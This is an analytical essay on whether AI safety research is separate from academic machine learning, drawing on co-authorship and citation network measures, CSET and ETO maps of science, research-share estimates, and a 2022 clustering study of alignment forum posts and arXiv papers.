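# Co-authorship and citation evidence on the separation between AI safety and academic machine learning

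## The claim of separation and how networks measure it

AI safety is research that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term mainly for technical work on unintended behaviour: making models robust to unusual inputs, interpreting what happens inside them, and getting them to learn what people actually want. The models come from mainstream machine learning, a much larger field whose main conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Academic machine learning is the part of that field based in universities. The safety community consists of researchers and organisations, inside or outside universities, that say they aim to prevent harm from advanced AI. People often say that this community developed separately from academic machine learning, with its own donors, meeting places and publishing habits.

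Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the usual history. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his writing with drawing them into alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human values. Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley brought the subject into universities, but until recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Meanwhile, the community gained non-profit labs, training programmes, and donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for causes where money does the most good. (One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) It also gained the online forum LessWrong and, in 2018, the more selective Alignment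 Forum, where researchers post alignment work without journal or conference review. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge.

Members explain the distance in several ways. Krueger once listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning venues: they already work with the people they want to talk to, they do not know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time at the frontier. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, blames vocabulary. Alignment researchers talked about corrigibility or situational awareness, while their mainstream colleagues thought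 of a goal as a reward function, and translating between the two was slow and thankless. He now thinks the community tried too hard to translate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attributes the gap to different standards of evidence, since mainstream papers report average performance on benchmarks and alignment research requires evidence about the worst case.

Other accounts suggest less separation. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already described safety workshops as a regular fixture at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, another large AI conference. Impressions like these cannot settle how separate the two communities are, but counting papers might narrow the question.

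### Three claims that counts can test

The claim of separation can be split into three claims that data could refute: safety researchers rarely write papers with mainstream researchers, the two groups rarely cite each other, and they publish in different venues.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A researcher at a safety non-profit may often cite mainstream papers but never co-author with the people who wrote them. A professor may publish a safety paper at ICML with co-authors who are all from the safety community. Citation can also run one way, because a safety paper about language models can hardly avoid citing mainstream work on them, while mainstream researchers need not cite the safety paper. The citation claim therefore needs two numbers, one for each direction.

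Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference exists exclusively for AI safety. In the claim about venues, "different places" therefore means forum posts, preprints and company websites for safety research, and conference proceedings for academic machine learning. This also affects the other two claims, because a study that counts only conference papers leaves out the safety researchers who never submit to conferences, and the claim of separation is mostly about them.

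### How a paper becomes data

Every count starts from a corpus, the set of papers a study includes. A corpus is easy to assemble for a field with its own conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI safety with AI ethics, the research on bias, fairness and other present harms. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from its two main conferences since 2018. For safety, they had to assemble 1,780 papers by extending an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work with papers and preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers. The choice of labs and researchers partly determines the result, because if they all come from the core of the community, their co-authors will look like a closely connected group.

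Measuring the separation also requires deciding what counts as safety. CSET calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all" and settles on three areas: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest rule, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and find that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about the field. A broad rule includes many robustness papers by people with no ties to the Alignment Forum, so the two communities blend in the network, while a rule that looks for words such as "existential risk" picks out a small group with dense internal ties.

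Labels also go out of date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, began largely as a safety idea. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that RLHF preprints grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and concludes that the method was absorbed into mainstream practice. An analyst who keeps classifying RLHF as safety will see the communities merge over those years, but may see no movement if they drop the label once the method becomes standard.

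When the points in the network are people, they also need labels, and the easy way to label them is by their papers. But this can create some of the separation that the study then measures. Suppose eight people write one safety paper together and nothing else in the corpus. All eight become safety authors, and every tie among them counts as a tie within the group. Labelling people by employer, or by work from before the study period, would avoid this problem.

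When two researchers share a name, a network can merge them into one person and falsely link unrelated groups. It can also lose a real link by splitting a researcher who publishes under two spellings into two people. These errors are more common with forum writing because many people post under handles. Ngo, for example, credits ideas to writers known as Janus and nostalgebraist, and no program will match those handles to a conference author list unaided.

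Finally the analyst draws the ties, and there are four common kinds.

A co-authorship tie joins two people who have written a paper together. A paper with $n$ authors produces $n(n-1)/2$ ties, so a team of eight produces 28. Large teams therefore dominate the network unless the analyst gives their ties less weight. The network records publicly acknowledged collaboration but misses advice, shared offices and arguments in comment threads.

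Direct citation links a paper to the earlier work in its reference list. It shows that the writers knew of the earlier work and had some use for it, possibly to criticize it. *What holds AI safety together*, a study of well-known safety papers, uses co-authorship instead, partly because it is hard to tell whether a citation expresses approval. Its researchers also saw no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a field of posts and preprints.

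Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both, and each further paper that does so strengthens the link. It reflects how later writers group earlier work, so it can keep changing for decades. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same sources, and its strength is the number of references they share. This number is fixed once both papers are published. A safety paper and a mainstream paper that both cite the same twenty papers about language models are strongly coupled even if neither side ever cites the other. A map based on coupling could therefore place two groups close together even though they do not read each other's work.

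Even specialists can confuse co-authorship ties with citation ties. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits a 2025 study with finding strong "citation homophily" in the safety and ethics communities. That study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured co-authorship. Co-authors probably cite each other as well, but confirming that would require a separate count of citations.

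### An invented network of 1,000 authors

After defining the ties, researchers have to summarize them as a number. Group size causes most of the difficulty, as a hypothetical example shows.

In an example network of 1,000 authors, 20 belong to the safety community and 980 to mainstream machine learning. Each author has ten ties, and each tie has two ends, one for each author it connects, so the network has 10,000 tie ends and 5,000 ties. Safety authors have 200 of the tie ends, and 80 of those lead to other safety authors. A tie between two safety authors has both its ends in the group, so those 80 ends make 40 ties. The other 120 lead to mainstream authors and make 120 cross ties. Mainstream authors have 9,800 tie ends, of which 120 lead to safety authors and the remaining 9,680 make 4,840 ties between mainstream authors.

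Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. With $I$ for ties inside groups and $E$ for ties between them,

$$H = \frac{I}{I+E} = \frac{40 + 4{,}840}{5{,}000} = 97.6\%.$$

The 97.6% share of same-group ties is only slightly higher than chance would produce. If everybody chose partners at random, a tie would join two safety authors with probability $0.02^2$ and two mainstream authors with probability $0.98^2$, for a total of about 96.1%. Almost all of the 97.6% is therefore due to nearly everyone in the network being a mainstream author. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) warn in *Homophily in Complex Networks* that this measure is unreliable for comparing networks with different group sizes, as this example shows.

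The E-I index subtracts internal ties from external ones and divides by all ties:

$$\text{E-I} = \frac{E-I}{E+I} = \frac{120-4{,}880}{5{,}000} = -0.952.$$

The E-I index runs from −1, where every tie stays inside a group, to +1, where every tie crosses. It equals $1-2H$, so it contains the same information as homophily and has the same defect. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter users, correctly describes zero as a balance of internal and external ties. Readers naturally take zero as the neutral point, but random mixing gives −0.922 in the invented network. In a worked example in netseg's *Krackhardt’s EI Score*, a documentation page for network software, two groups of 60 score −0.88 when a tie within a group is 20 times as likely as a tie across. So −0.88 means heavy segregation between equal groups, while an even lower value can mean no segregation when one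 group is tiny.

A better approach asks about the small group on its own. *Overall Behavioural Index (OBI) For Measuring Segregation* (2021) gives the in-group share as twice the group's internal ties over all its tie ends. For the safety authors that is $(2 \times 40)/(2 \times 40 + 120)$, or 40%. The share to expect by chance is the group's share of all tie ends, 2%. (*Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) uses the stricter version, in which nobody can choose themselves: 19 possible partners out of 999, or 1.9%.) The ratio of observed to expected is then

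$$\frac{40\%}{2\%} = 20.$$

The Coleman index rescales the same comparison so that 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete closure. Here it is $(0.40-0.02)/(1-0.02)$, or 0.39.

Modularity goes back to the whole network and adds up, over the groups, how far in-group ties exceed expectation:

$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right),$$

where $e_{ii}$ is the fraction of all ties that lie inside group $i$ and $a_i$ is that group's share of tie ends. The result is $0.976 - 0.9608$, or 0.015. It looks negligible, but with groups this uneven the largest possible value is only 0.039, against 0.5 for two equal groups. Dividing $Q$ by its maximum gives assortativity, a coefficient that is positive when like connects to like, zero under random mixing and negative when unlike connects to unlike. Here it comes to 0.39 again. With two groups it always matches the Coleman index, provided that expected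 shares come from tie ends.

| Measure | Invented network | Random mixing | No cross ties at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall homophily | 97.6% | 96.1% | 100% |
| E-I index | −0.952 | −0.922 | −1 |
| Safety in-group share | 40% | 2% | 100% |
| Observed over expected | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| Modularity | 0.015 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Assortativity | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |

### What "by chance" means

In the example, every author has ten tie ends, so one multiplication gives the chance value. Real authors differ greatly in output, so analysts usually build a null model, a randomised version of the network, to estimate what a measure would be by chance. Two types of null model are common.

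The label shuffle keeps every tie in place and reassigns the group labels at random. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, recomputing the measure each time, and compares the real value with the shuffled ones. In the invented network, an average shuffle leaves about 1.9 ties between safety authors, while the actual number is 40.

The degree-preserving null model keeps each author's label and number of ties but randomizes who is tied to whom. It repeatedly takes two ties, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, until the original partnerships are gone. When all authors are equally active, this model and the label shuffle give nearly the same answer, but they differ when one group is busier. If each of the 20 safety authors had 30 tie ends instead of ten, the group would hold 600 of 10,400, and the in-group share would be near 5.8% in the rewired network but would stay near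 2% under the shuffle. An analyst who used only the shuffle would mistake some of the group's productivity for a preference for its own members.

Neither method identifies the cause of the pattern it detects. Co-authorship networks consist largely of teams, and teams form in labs, so any label that follows labs, even one for the building people work in, will easily show more separation than either null model predicts. Niezink (2025), in *The E-I index uncovered*, adds that researchers often misinterpret permutation tests of the E-I index, and that the choice of null distribution can change whether a result is significant.

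### Isolated and well connected at once

The safety group in the invented network can accurately be described as either isolated or outward-looking. Safety authors work with each other 20 times as often as chance predicts, and at least 860 of the 980 mainstream authors have no safety co-author, which suggests isolation. But 60% of the safety authors' tie ends go outside the group, so the typical safety author has six mainstream ties and four safety ones. The E-I index for the safety group alone, with 120 external ties and 40 internal, is +0.5, which also suggests an outward-looking group.

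The number of cross ties helps to reconcile them. Random mixing would produce about 196, and the network has 120. Collaboration across the line therefore happens at roughly three-fifths of the chance rate, which sounds much less dramatic than "20 times" but describes the same 5,000 ties. A small group has so few potential partners inside it that a modest preference for working with insiders greatly multiplies the in-group figure while barely reducing the group's contact with everyone else. When a study reports only one of these numbers, it is worth calculating the others before accepting its description of the separation.

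Growth makes comparisons over time even harder. Suppose the safety group grows from 20 authors to 100 while the total stays at 1,000. Its expected in-group share rises from 2% to 10% with no change in anyone's behaviour. In the original network, an in-group share of 40% means that safety authors favour each available safety colleague over each available outsider by a factor of about 33. If that preference stays the same after the growth, their in-group share rises to about 78% because they have more safety colleagues to choose from, while the ratio of actual to expected share falls from 20 to about 8. A reader could therefore conclude from the share that the community is closing itself off, or from the ratio that it is opening up, even though its members' preference has not changed.

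Better measures reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the same scenario, the Coleman index rises from 0.39 to 0.76. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) uses simulated networks to show that the index shifts with group size and with how active each group is. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, found that assortativity has the same weakness. Even when the preference for one's own group is fixed, the coefficient can fall from 0.6 to nearly zero as the minority shrinks. They also studied a co-authorship network of computer scientists, labelled by gender. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of women rose from 11% to 21%, and assortativity rose from 0.04 or 0.06 (their text and table disagree) to 0.10. That rise looks like growing segregation, but once Karimi and Oliveira adjusted for group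 size, the coefficient stayed at about 0.15 throughout. The safety community has also grown quickly, so a trend in its unadjusted numbers may reflect that growth rather than a change in separation.

### The study that nobody seems to have done

The obvious test would place in one network everyone who publishes at the main machine learning conferences and everyone who writes safety preprints and forum posts, with names matched and a defensible community label for each person. As of October 2026, searches by method and by community name had found no such study, only related ones, though they could easily have missed an unpublished thesis or a forum analysis.

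*Mind the Gap!* comes closest on method, but it compares safety authors with ethics authors and leaves out the rest of machine learning. CSET's map of science uses citations between papers to place safety among other machine learning research. *What holds AI safety together* covers only the safety community.

In a newer study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score safety and ethics papers on how far each engages with the other field, from not mentioning it to making the relationship its central topic, and on how far it combines the concerns of both. By that measure, 95.4% of the papers fall under "disengagement". The figure needs care, because a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss a neighbouring field, yet it gets the lowest engagement score if it doesn't mention one. The result is at best suggestive about separation from machine learning, since it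 again compares safety with ethics.

Other recent studies measure something other than ties between people or papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) builds a network of words, linking those that occur in the same title or abstract. Its clusters, which include safe reinforcement learning and supervised learning, support a reading of AI safety as an extension of ordinary engineering safety, but two groups can use all the same words without writing together or citing each other. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures how many of 69,290 papers from ten large conferences concern safety, which bears on the claim about venues but not on the other two claims. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts events, grants and preprints.

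The gap probably exists because the data are hard to combine. Conference proceedings have clean author lists that anyone can download, while safety work is scattered across preprint servers, company blogs and forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect much of the safety work they used by hand from the websites of individual labs and researchers. Joining the two sets of records would take a lot of tedious name matching before anyone could compute an index.

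## Where safety papers sit in a citation map of science

A citation map avoids most of that name matching because its points are papers, not people. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes one that covers all of science. An algorithm sorts publications into clusters whose papers cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. Clusters with more citations between them lie closer together on the map. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used this map to look for safety research within machine learning.

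The brief is now dated because it uses a version of the map from before August 2021, when ChatGPT did not exist and RLHF was still a specialist method. It is still a useful test of whether safety research was separate from the rest of machine learning. Safety researchers' papers should have formed their own clusters if the researchers mostly cited each other, and been mixed in with other machine learning papers if they were ordinary machine learning researchers with a particular interest.

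### From a keyword list to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya began with three documents: DeepMind's description of its safety work, a list of research topics from an AI fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The safety community therefore supplied the description of what to look for. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has also given CSET more than $100 million, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.)

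They drew keywords from these documents to cover robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Some were ordinary engineering terms, such as "fail-safe" and "error correction". Others rarely occur outside the safety community, such as "corrigibility", a system's willingness to let people correct it, and "wireheading", a system's tampering with its own reward. They left out "distributional shift", the problem of a model receiving data unlike its training data, because researchers use the term throughout machine learning.

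A cluster became a candidate if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. Forty-two clusters met both conditions. The low keyword threshold let in clusters whose authors worked on the same problems under other names, but also many irrelevant ones, which Toner and Acharya then removed by hand. For each candidate, they read 20 to 30 titles from the previous five years: the ten most-cited papers, the ten with the most citation links inside the cluster, and up to ten reviews. This excluded clusters on spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records, and left 13.

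Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 clusters, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within about ten percentage points. They discarded the five clusters where the estimated share was below 40%. All five were interpretability candidates, including one on natural language processing where they found it hard to separate work on understanding models from work on improving them. The remaining eight clusters held 15,197 papers.

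| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Relevant, main text | Relevant, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) | 4,406 | 96% | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% | 79% |
| Interpretability | Techniques for understanding models, mostly neural networks | 3,521 | 86% | 86% |
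| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, feedback or demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% | 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% | 59% |

The brief does not explain the discrepancy in the last two rows. A gap of three points is trivial, but the gap between 81% and 56% is well outside the stated margin of error. Toner and Acharya may have changed their minds about whether to count learning from demonstrations, in which a robot copies what a person does. They call their decision to include it borderline, and the cluster contains a good deal of it. Both figures are above the 40% threshold, so the list of clusters does not change. Multiplying each cluster's size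 by its relevance gives roughly 12,700 safety papers with the main text's figures and 12,400 with the appendix's.

### Safety topics with mainstream authors

The most-cited papers in these eight clusters come from mainstream machine learning and robotics. In robustness, they are the two papers from 2014 and 2015 that introduced adversarial examples. The second had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the brief. In interpretability, a 2014 paper on visualizing image-recognition networks has over twice as many citations as the next most-cited paper. In reward learning, the most-cited papers are a 2009 survey of robots learning by demonstration and papers from 2000 and 2004 on inferring a reward function from behaviour.

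Toner and Acharya noticed the mismatch in reward learning. They knew of individual researchers who studied it out of concern about giving AI systems the wrong goals, but much of the literature seemed to come from researchers with other motives, such as making robots more responsive to their users. They concluded that the area fits awkwardly under AI safety. Something similar may be true of adversarial examples, where they wondered whether the topic's prestige had drawn researchers away from related problems.

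These clusters are therefore evidence about topics. By about 2020, thousands of researchers were working on problems that the safety community had listed as its own, and they cited each other as researchers in any technical field do. A paper on adversarial examples by a member of the safety community would probably have been in the same cluster of 4,406 papers as everyone else's. The clusters count against a strong version of the separation claim, in which nobody in mainstream research worked on safety problems, but they don't show whether mainstream researchers read the safety community's own writing.

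### *Concrete Problems* among the futurists

In an appendix, Toner and Acharya describe a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers that they came across while exploring the map. They judged about 41% of these papers relevant to AI safety. The cluster, which they call a "grab bag" on AI futures, contains philosophical work on AI risk, superintelligence and the singularity, along with studies of public attitudes and a small amount of technical safety research.

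Its most-cited item by far was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was second. Two more books followed, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988).

AI researchers wrote "Concrete Problems" for other AI researchers, to turn philosophical worries about advanced AI into technical problems that their colleagues could work on. But its citations placed it with the philosophy and futurism, while work on adversarial examples had its own large technical cluster. It appears that mainstream researchers had taken up a safety topic that grew out of their own work, while the best-known attempt to bring them the safety community's concerns was still circulating mainly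 among people who already discussed AI risk.

That reading is plausible, but the paper's placement could also be a product of the clustering method. The algorithm puts each paper in a single cluster, however many fields cite it, and "Concrete Problems" set out five different problems, each with its own technical literature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 papers cite it, 250 from the futures cluster and 75 from each of ten technical clusters. A simple rule that assigns a paper to the cluster with the most links would put it in the futures cluster, even though three-quarters of the papers citing it are technical. Real clustering algorithms take more into account, but they also have to choose one cluster. A paper on a single technique, such as adversarial examples, doesn't have this problem, because most of its citations come from one cluster.

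A paper can also share a cluster with Kurzweil without sharing his readers. Toner and Acharya think many papers cite *Mind Children* only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than abstract reasoning. Such a citation isn't evidence of an interest in AI risk, but it still pulls the citing paper towards this cluster.

The way the cluster was found is another reason for caution. It failed the brief's own test because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers, and Toner and Acharya added it only because they happened to notice it. The test removes clusters that mix safety writing with philosophy or futurism, so it may have removed others that nobody noticed. Because the cluster failed the test, the headline figure of 15,197 papers does not include "Concrete Problems". The relevance estimate of 41%, with its margin of ten points, is also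 too close to the 40% cut-off to show that the cluster would have passed the final step.

The map also omits forum posts. CSET assembled its data from scholarly databases and a preprint server, so a citation from an Alignment Forum post did not affect where a paper appeared on the map.

### A map that keeps changing

CSET had already replaced the clusters in the brief by the time it was published. The centre linked more data to the map and adopted a more stable clustering method in August 2021, according to its *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters*. Toner and Acharya list the closest new match for each old cluster, including the one on AI futures, but they don't record whether "Concrete Problems" was placed in the same new cluster as its old neighbours.

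CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which now maintains the map of science, explains in its *Documentation* for the cluster dataset that the clustering algorithm involves chance. Without safeguards, it often assigns the same document to different clusters on different runs. The present version reduces this problem by setting aside weakly connected papers and unstable links before it forms the clusters. A single paper's position on an older, less stable map is therefore weaker evidence than the existence of a cluster with thousands of papers on one subject.

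A larger change came in December 2025, when ETO began to group papers by the wording of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that some of the old clusters mixed "wildly different themes or subjects" merely because one article had cited another. A cluster that holds both a technical research agenda and a forecast of the singularity may fit that description. The new map has nearly 92,000 clusters, which do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones.

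This is an improvement for most users, but it makes the map less suitable for measuring separation, because shared vocabulary can now help put two groups in one cluster. The dataset that ETO released in July 2026 includes the publications in each cluster, so anyone can look up where "Concrete Problems" is, though its placement will reflect its wording as well as who cites it.

The definition of an "AI safety cluster" has also become looser. According to the map's *Documentation*, ETO's AI safety filter returns every cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles concern safety, whereas Toner and Acharya required 40%. The prominent, fast-growing safety clusters that ETO picked out in 2024 covered themes including data poisoning, explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, the last two of which had no cluster in the 2022 brief.

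### Less than 1%, or about 2%

Toner and Acharya also compared their 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million in all the clusters that consisted mostly of AI papers. The ratio is about 0.8%, and they suggested that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research.

Two years later, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the share at 2%, with about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022 and growth of 315% over the period. This estimate and the earlier one come from the same centre. The research had grown in the meantime, but different ways of counting could explain most of the difference.

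| | Toner and Acharya | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | These areas plus bias, testing, monitoring, human-AI interaction and others |
| What they counted | Every paper in eight clusters | Individual articles, in any cluster |
| Period | Map from before August 2021, no starting year | 2017–2022 |
| Safety research | 15,197 papers | About 30,000 articles |
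| All AI research | Over 1.9 million papers | About 1.2 million articles |
| Share | 0.8% | "2%" (2.5% from the rounded totals) |

The total of 1.2 million comes from ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Toner and Acharya counted whole clusters, so they included some 2,500 papers that their own sampling suggests were irrelevant and missed any safety papers in other clusters. They mention reward-learning papers that probably fell into a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning. Their total for AI research also includes years when hardly anybody worked on safety, which lowers safety's share.

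ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. ETO calls this definition "broad by design". It includes articles on gender bias in a hiring tool and on training the people who use an AI system, but excludes articles on improving accuracy in general and most research on privacy.

But the broad definition ordinarily leaves out research agendas, and articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work are less likely to qualify. It also excludes theoretical arguments about ethics and work on AI's indirect effects on society, such as the destabilization of governments. Read literally, these rules would probably exclude both "Concrete Problems" and *Superintelligence*. ETO's total is twice as large as Toner and Acharya's but may still contain little of the writing that the safety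 community regards as its foundations.

The number is also less exact than it looks. ETO trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles by their titles, abstracts and other details, using 2,806 articles that its staff had labelled by hand. ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, the collection of scholarly articles behind both tools, reports that two people who labelled the same articles independently agreed 75% of the time. In testing, 73% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety had the same label from people, and it found 80% of the articles that people had labelled as safety. If these rates held everywhere, the errors would nearly cancel, and 30,000 marked articles would correspond to about 27,500 real ones. They may not hold, because the labelled articles came partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are far more common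 than in AI research at large.

ETO's 2% figure averages the six years from 2017 to 2022, so it doesn't show that safety's share of AI research was rising. Annual output grew by 121% for AI research as a whole over that period, while safety output more than quadrupled, so safety's yearly share rose by a factor of almost 1.9. *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's 2025 update, again gives about 2%, based on 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023.

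ETO's *AI safety* page has the newest figures, for 2019 to 2024. It attributes 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, to American organisations, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in all, of which safety makes up a little under 3%. These figures are too coarsely rounded to conclude much from the rise. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a different definition and a different total, and finds 4.2% among papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026.

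ETO lists Carnegie Mellon as the largest producer of the articles behind these percentages, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and MIT. No safety non-profit is among the top ten organisations. The top ten companies include the engineering firm Robert Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. By this definition most safety research is mainstream research, and its share of the field could double without any increase in papers from the community around the Alignment Forum.

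### Who does the citing

In ETO's first estimate, the average AI safety article had received 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the 2025 update, the figures were 28 and 16. These averages seem to contradict the idea that safety research is isolated, and might indicate that the rest of the field reads it with unusual interest.

The average number of citations doesn't show whether papers outside AI safety cite these articles, because ETO counts citations from any article in its corpus, including other safety articles. If each of the 30,000 articles cited 33 others from the same set, the average would be 33 without a single outside citation, though this is far-fetched for a collection that ranges from adversarial examples to user training.

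*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that AI papers funded by large technology companies are both more cited and more insular than others. Whether the same is true of safety papers is an open question, but their average citation count does not rule it out.

A small share of highly cited papers also raises the average. In ETO's newest tables, the 11,829 American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 (14%) are among the most-cited tenth of all safety articles in their year. They average 235.3 citations and account for about 68% of the total. The remaining 10,186 average about 18, so the typical American safety article has far fewer citations than the overall average.

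An analyst could make the missing measurement with published data. ETO publishes its safety labels for the papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, according to ETO's *Documentation* for that dataset. The analyst could find everything that cites the labelled papers and calculate what share of the citations comes from papers without the label. That would show how far safety research in the broad sense reaches the rest of AI. To measure the same for the safety community, the analyst would first need a list of the papers its members wrote.

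## Forum posts and preprints in the alignment literature to 2022

The closest thing to such a list came from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people new to the field carry out research projects. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) assembled a dataset to help newcomers find their way through a literature scattered across preprints, forum posts, blogs and talks. The dataset includes both forum posts and preprints, which CSET's map could not do, and records who wrote them. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues did not set out to measure separation from machine learning, and they did not map ties between authors. Their paper appeared in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so it describes a much smaller field than today's.

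### Choosing the papers

The full collection includes books, wikis, interview transcripts and more than 28,000 LessWrong posts. For the analysis, the team used only 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their preprints. They also gathered 1,679 other arXiv papers that these papers cite, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics for comparison.

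A web address identifies an Alignment Forum post, but someone has to judge which arXiv papers are about alignment. The team started from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 bibliography, *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel selected papers by motive, including a paper if concern about such AI had prompted it and leaving it out if it would probably have existed anyway. They thought there were "far too many papers that are merely relevant to safety", such as those on adversarial examples. CSET, which selected by topic, had found its largest safety cluster in that area.

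It is hard to tell from a paper why it was written. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the database's maintainers described Dan Hendrycks's papers as "very borderline" and expected to drop them at the next review, because he thought they would exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Hendrycks is nevertheless one of the most prolific authors in the 2022 corpus. Kirchner and colleagues had added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter that summarizes alignment research, and their own reading, so their corpus doesn't follow the motive rule strictly.

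### Sorting texts by their wording

To compare the articles, the team first gave each one's title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns text into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Similar texts get similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. SPECTER did not receive the authors' names.

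People can't visualise 768 dimensions, so the team used an algorithm called UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map. UMAP is designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort longer distances.

They then sorted the articles into groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. One forum reader assumed the team had run k-means on the two-dimensional map and worried about lost information, but a team member replied that they had used all 768 dimensions.

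The team plotted how much variation remained within the clusters as their number increased, and chose five because adding another cluster no longer reduced it much. They admit this choice is partly subjective. K-means also returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even if the articles don't fall into distinct groups, so the number of clusters is weak evidence of how divided the field was.

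They chose the cluster names after looking at the leading authors and skimming the articles. The last column of the table below sums the article counts of each cluster's five most prolific authors. This sum is an upper limit on the number of distinct articles, because an article co-written by two of them counts twice.

| Cluster | Subject | Mostly on | Articles | Most prolific authors | Share of top five, at most |
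|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | arXiv | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29), Russell (23) | 29% |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | Forum | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94), Wentworth (57) | 45% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14), Christiano (13) | 13% |
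| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Forum | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11), Clark (10) | 18% |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and acting on them | Forum | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29), Ngo and Shah (25 each) | 25% |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, although the two sources contain only 2,845 articles. The paper gives no reason for the extra 356, so the percentages are approximate.

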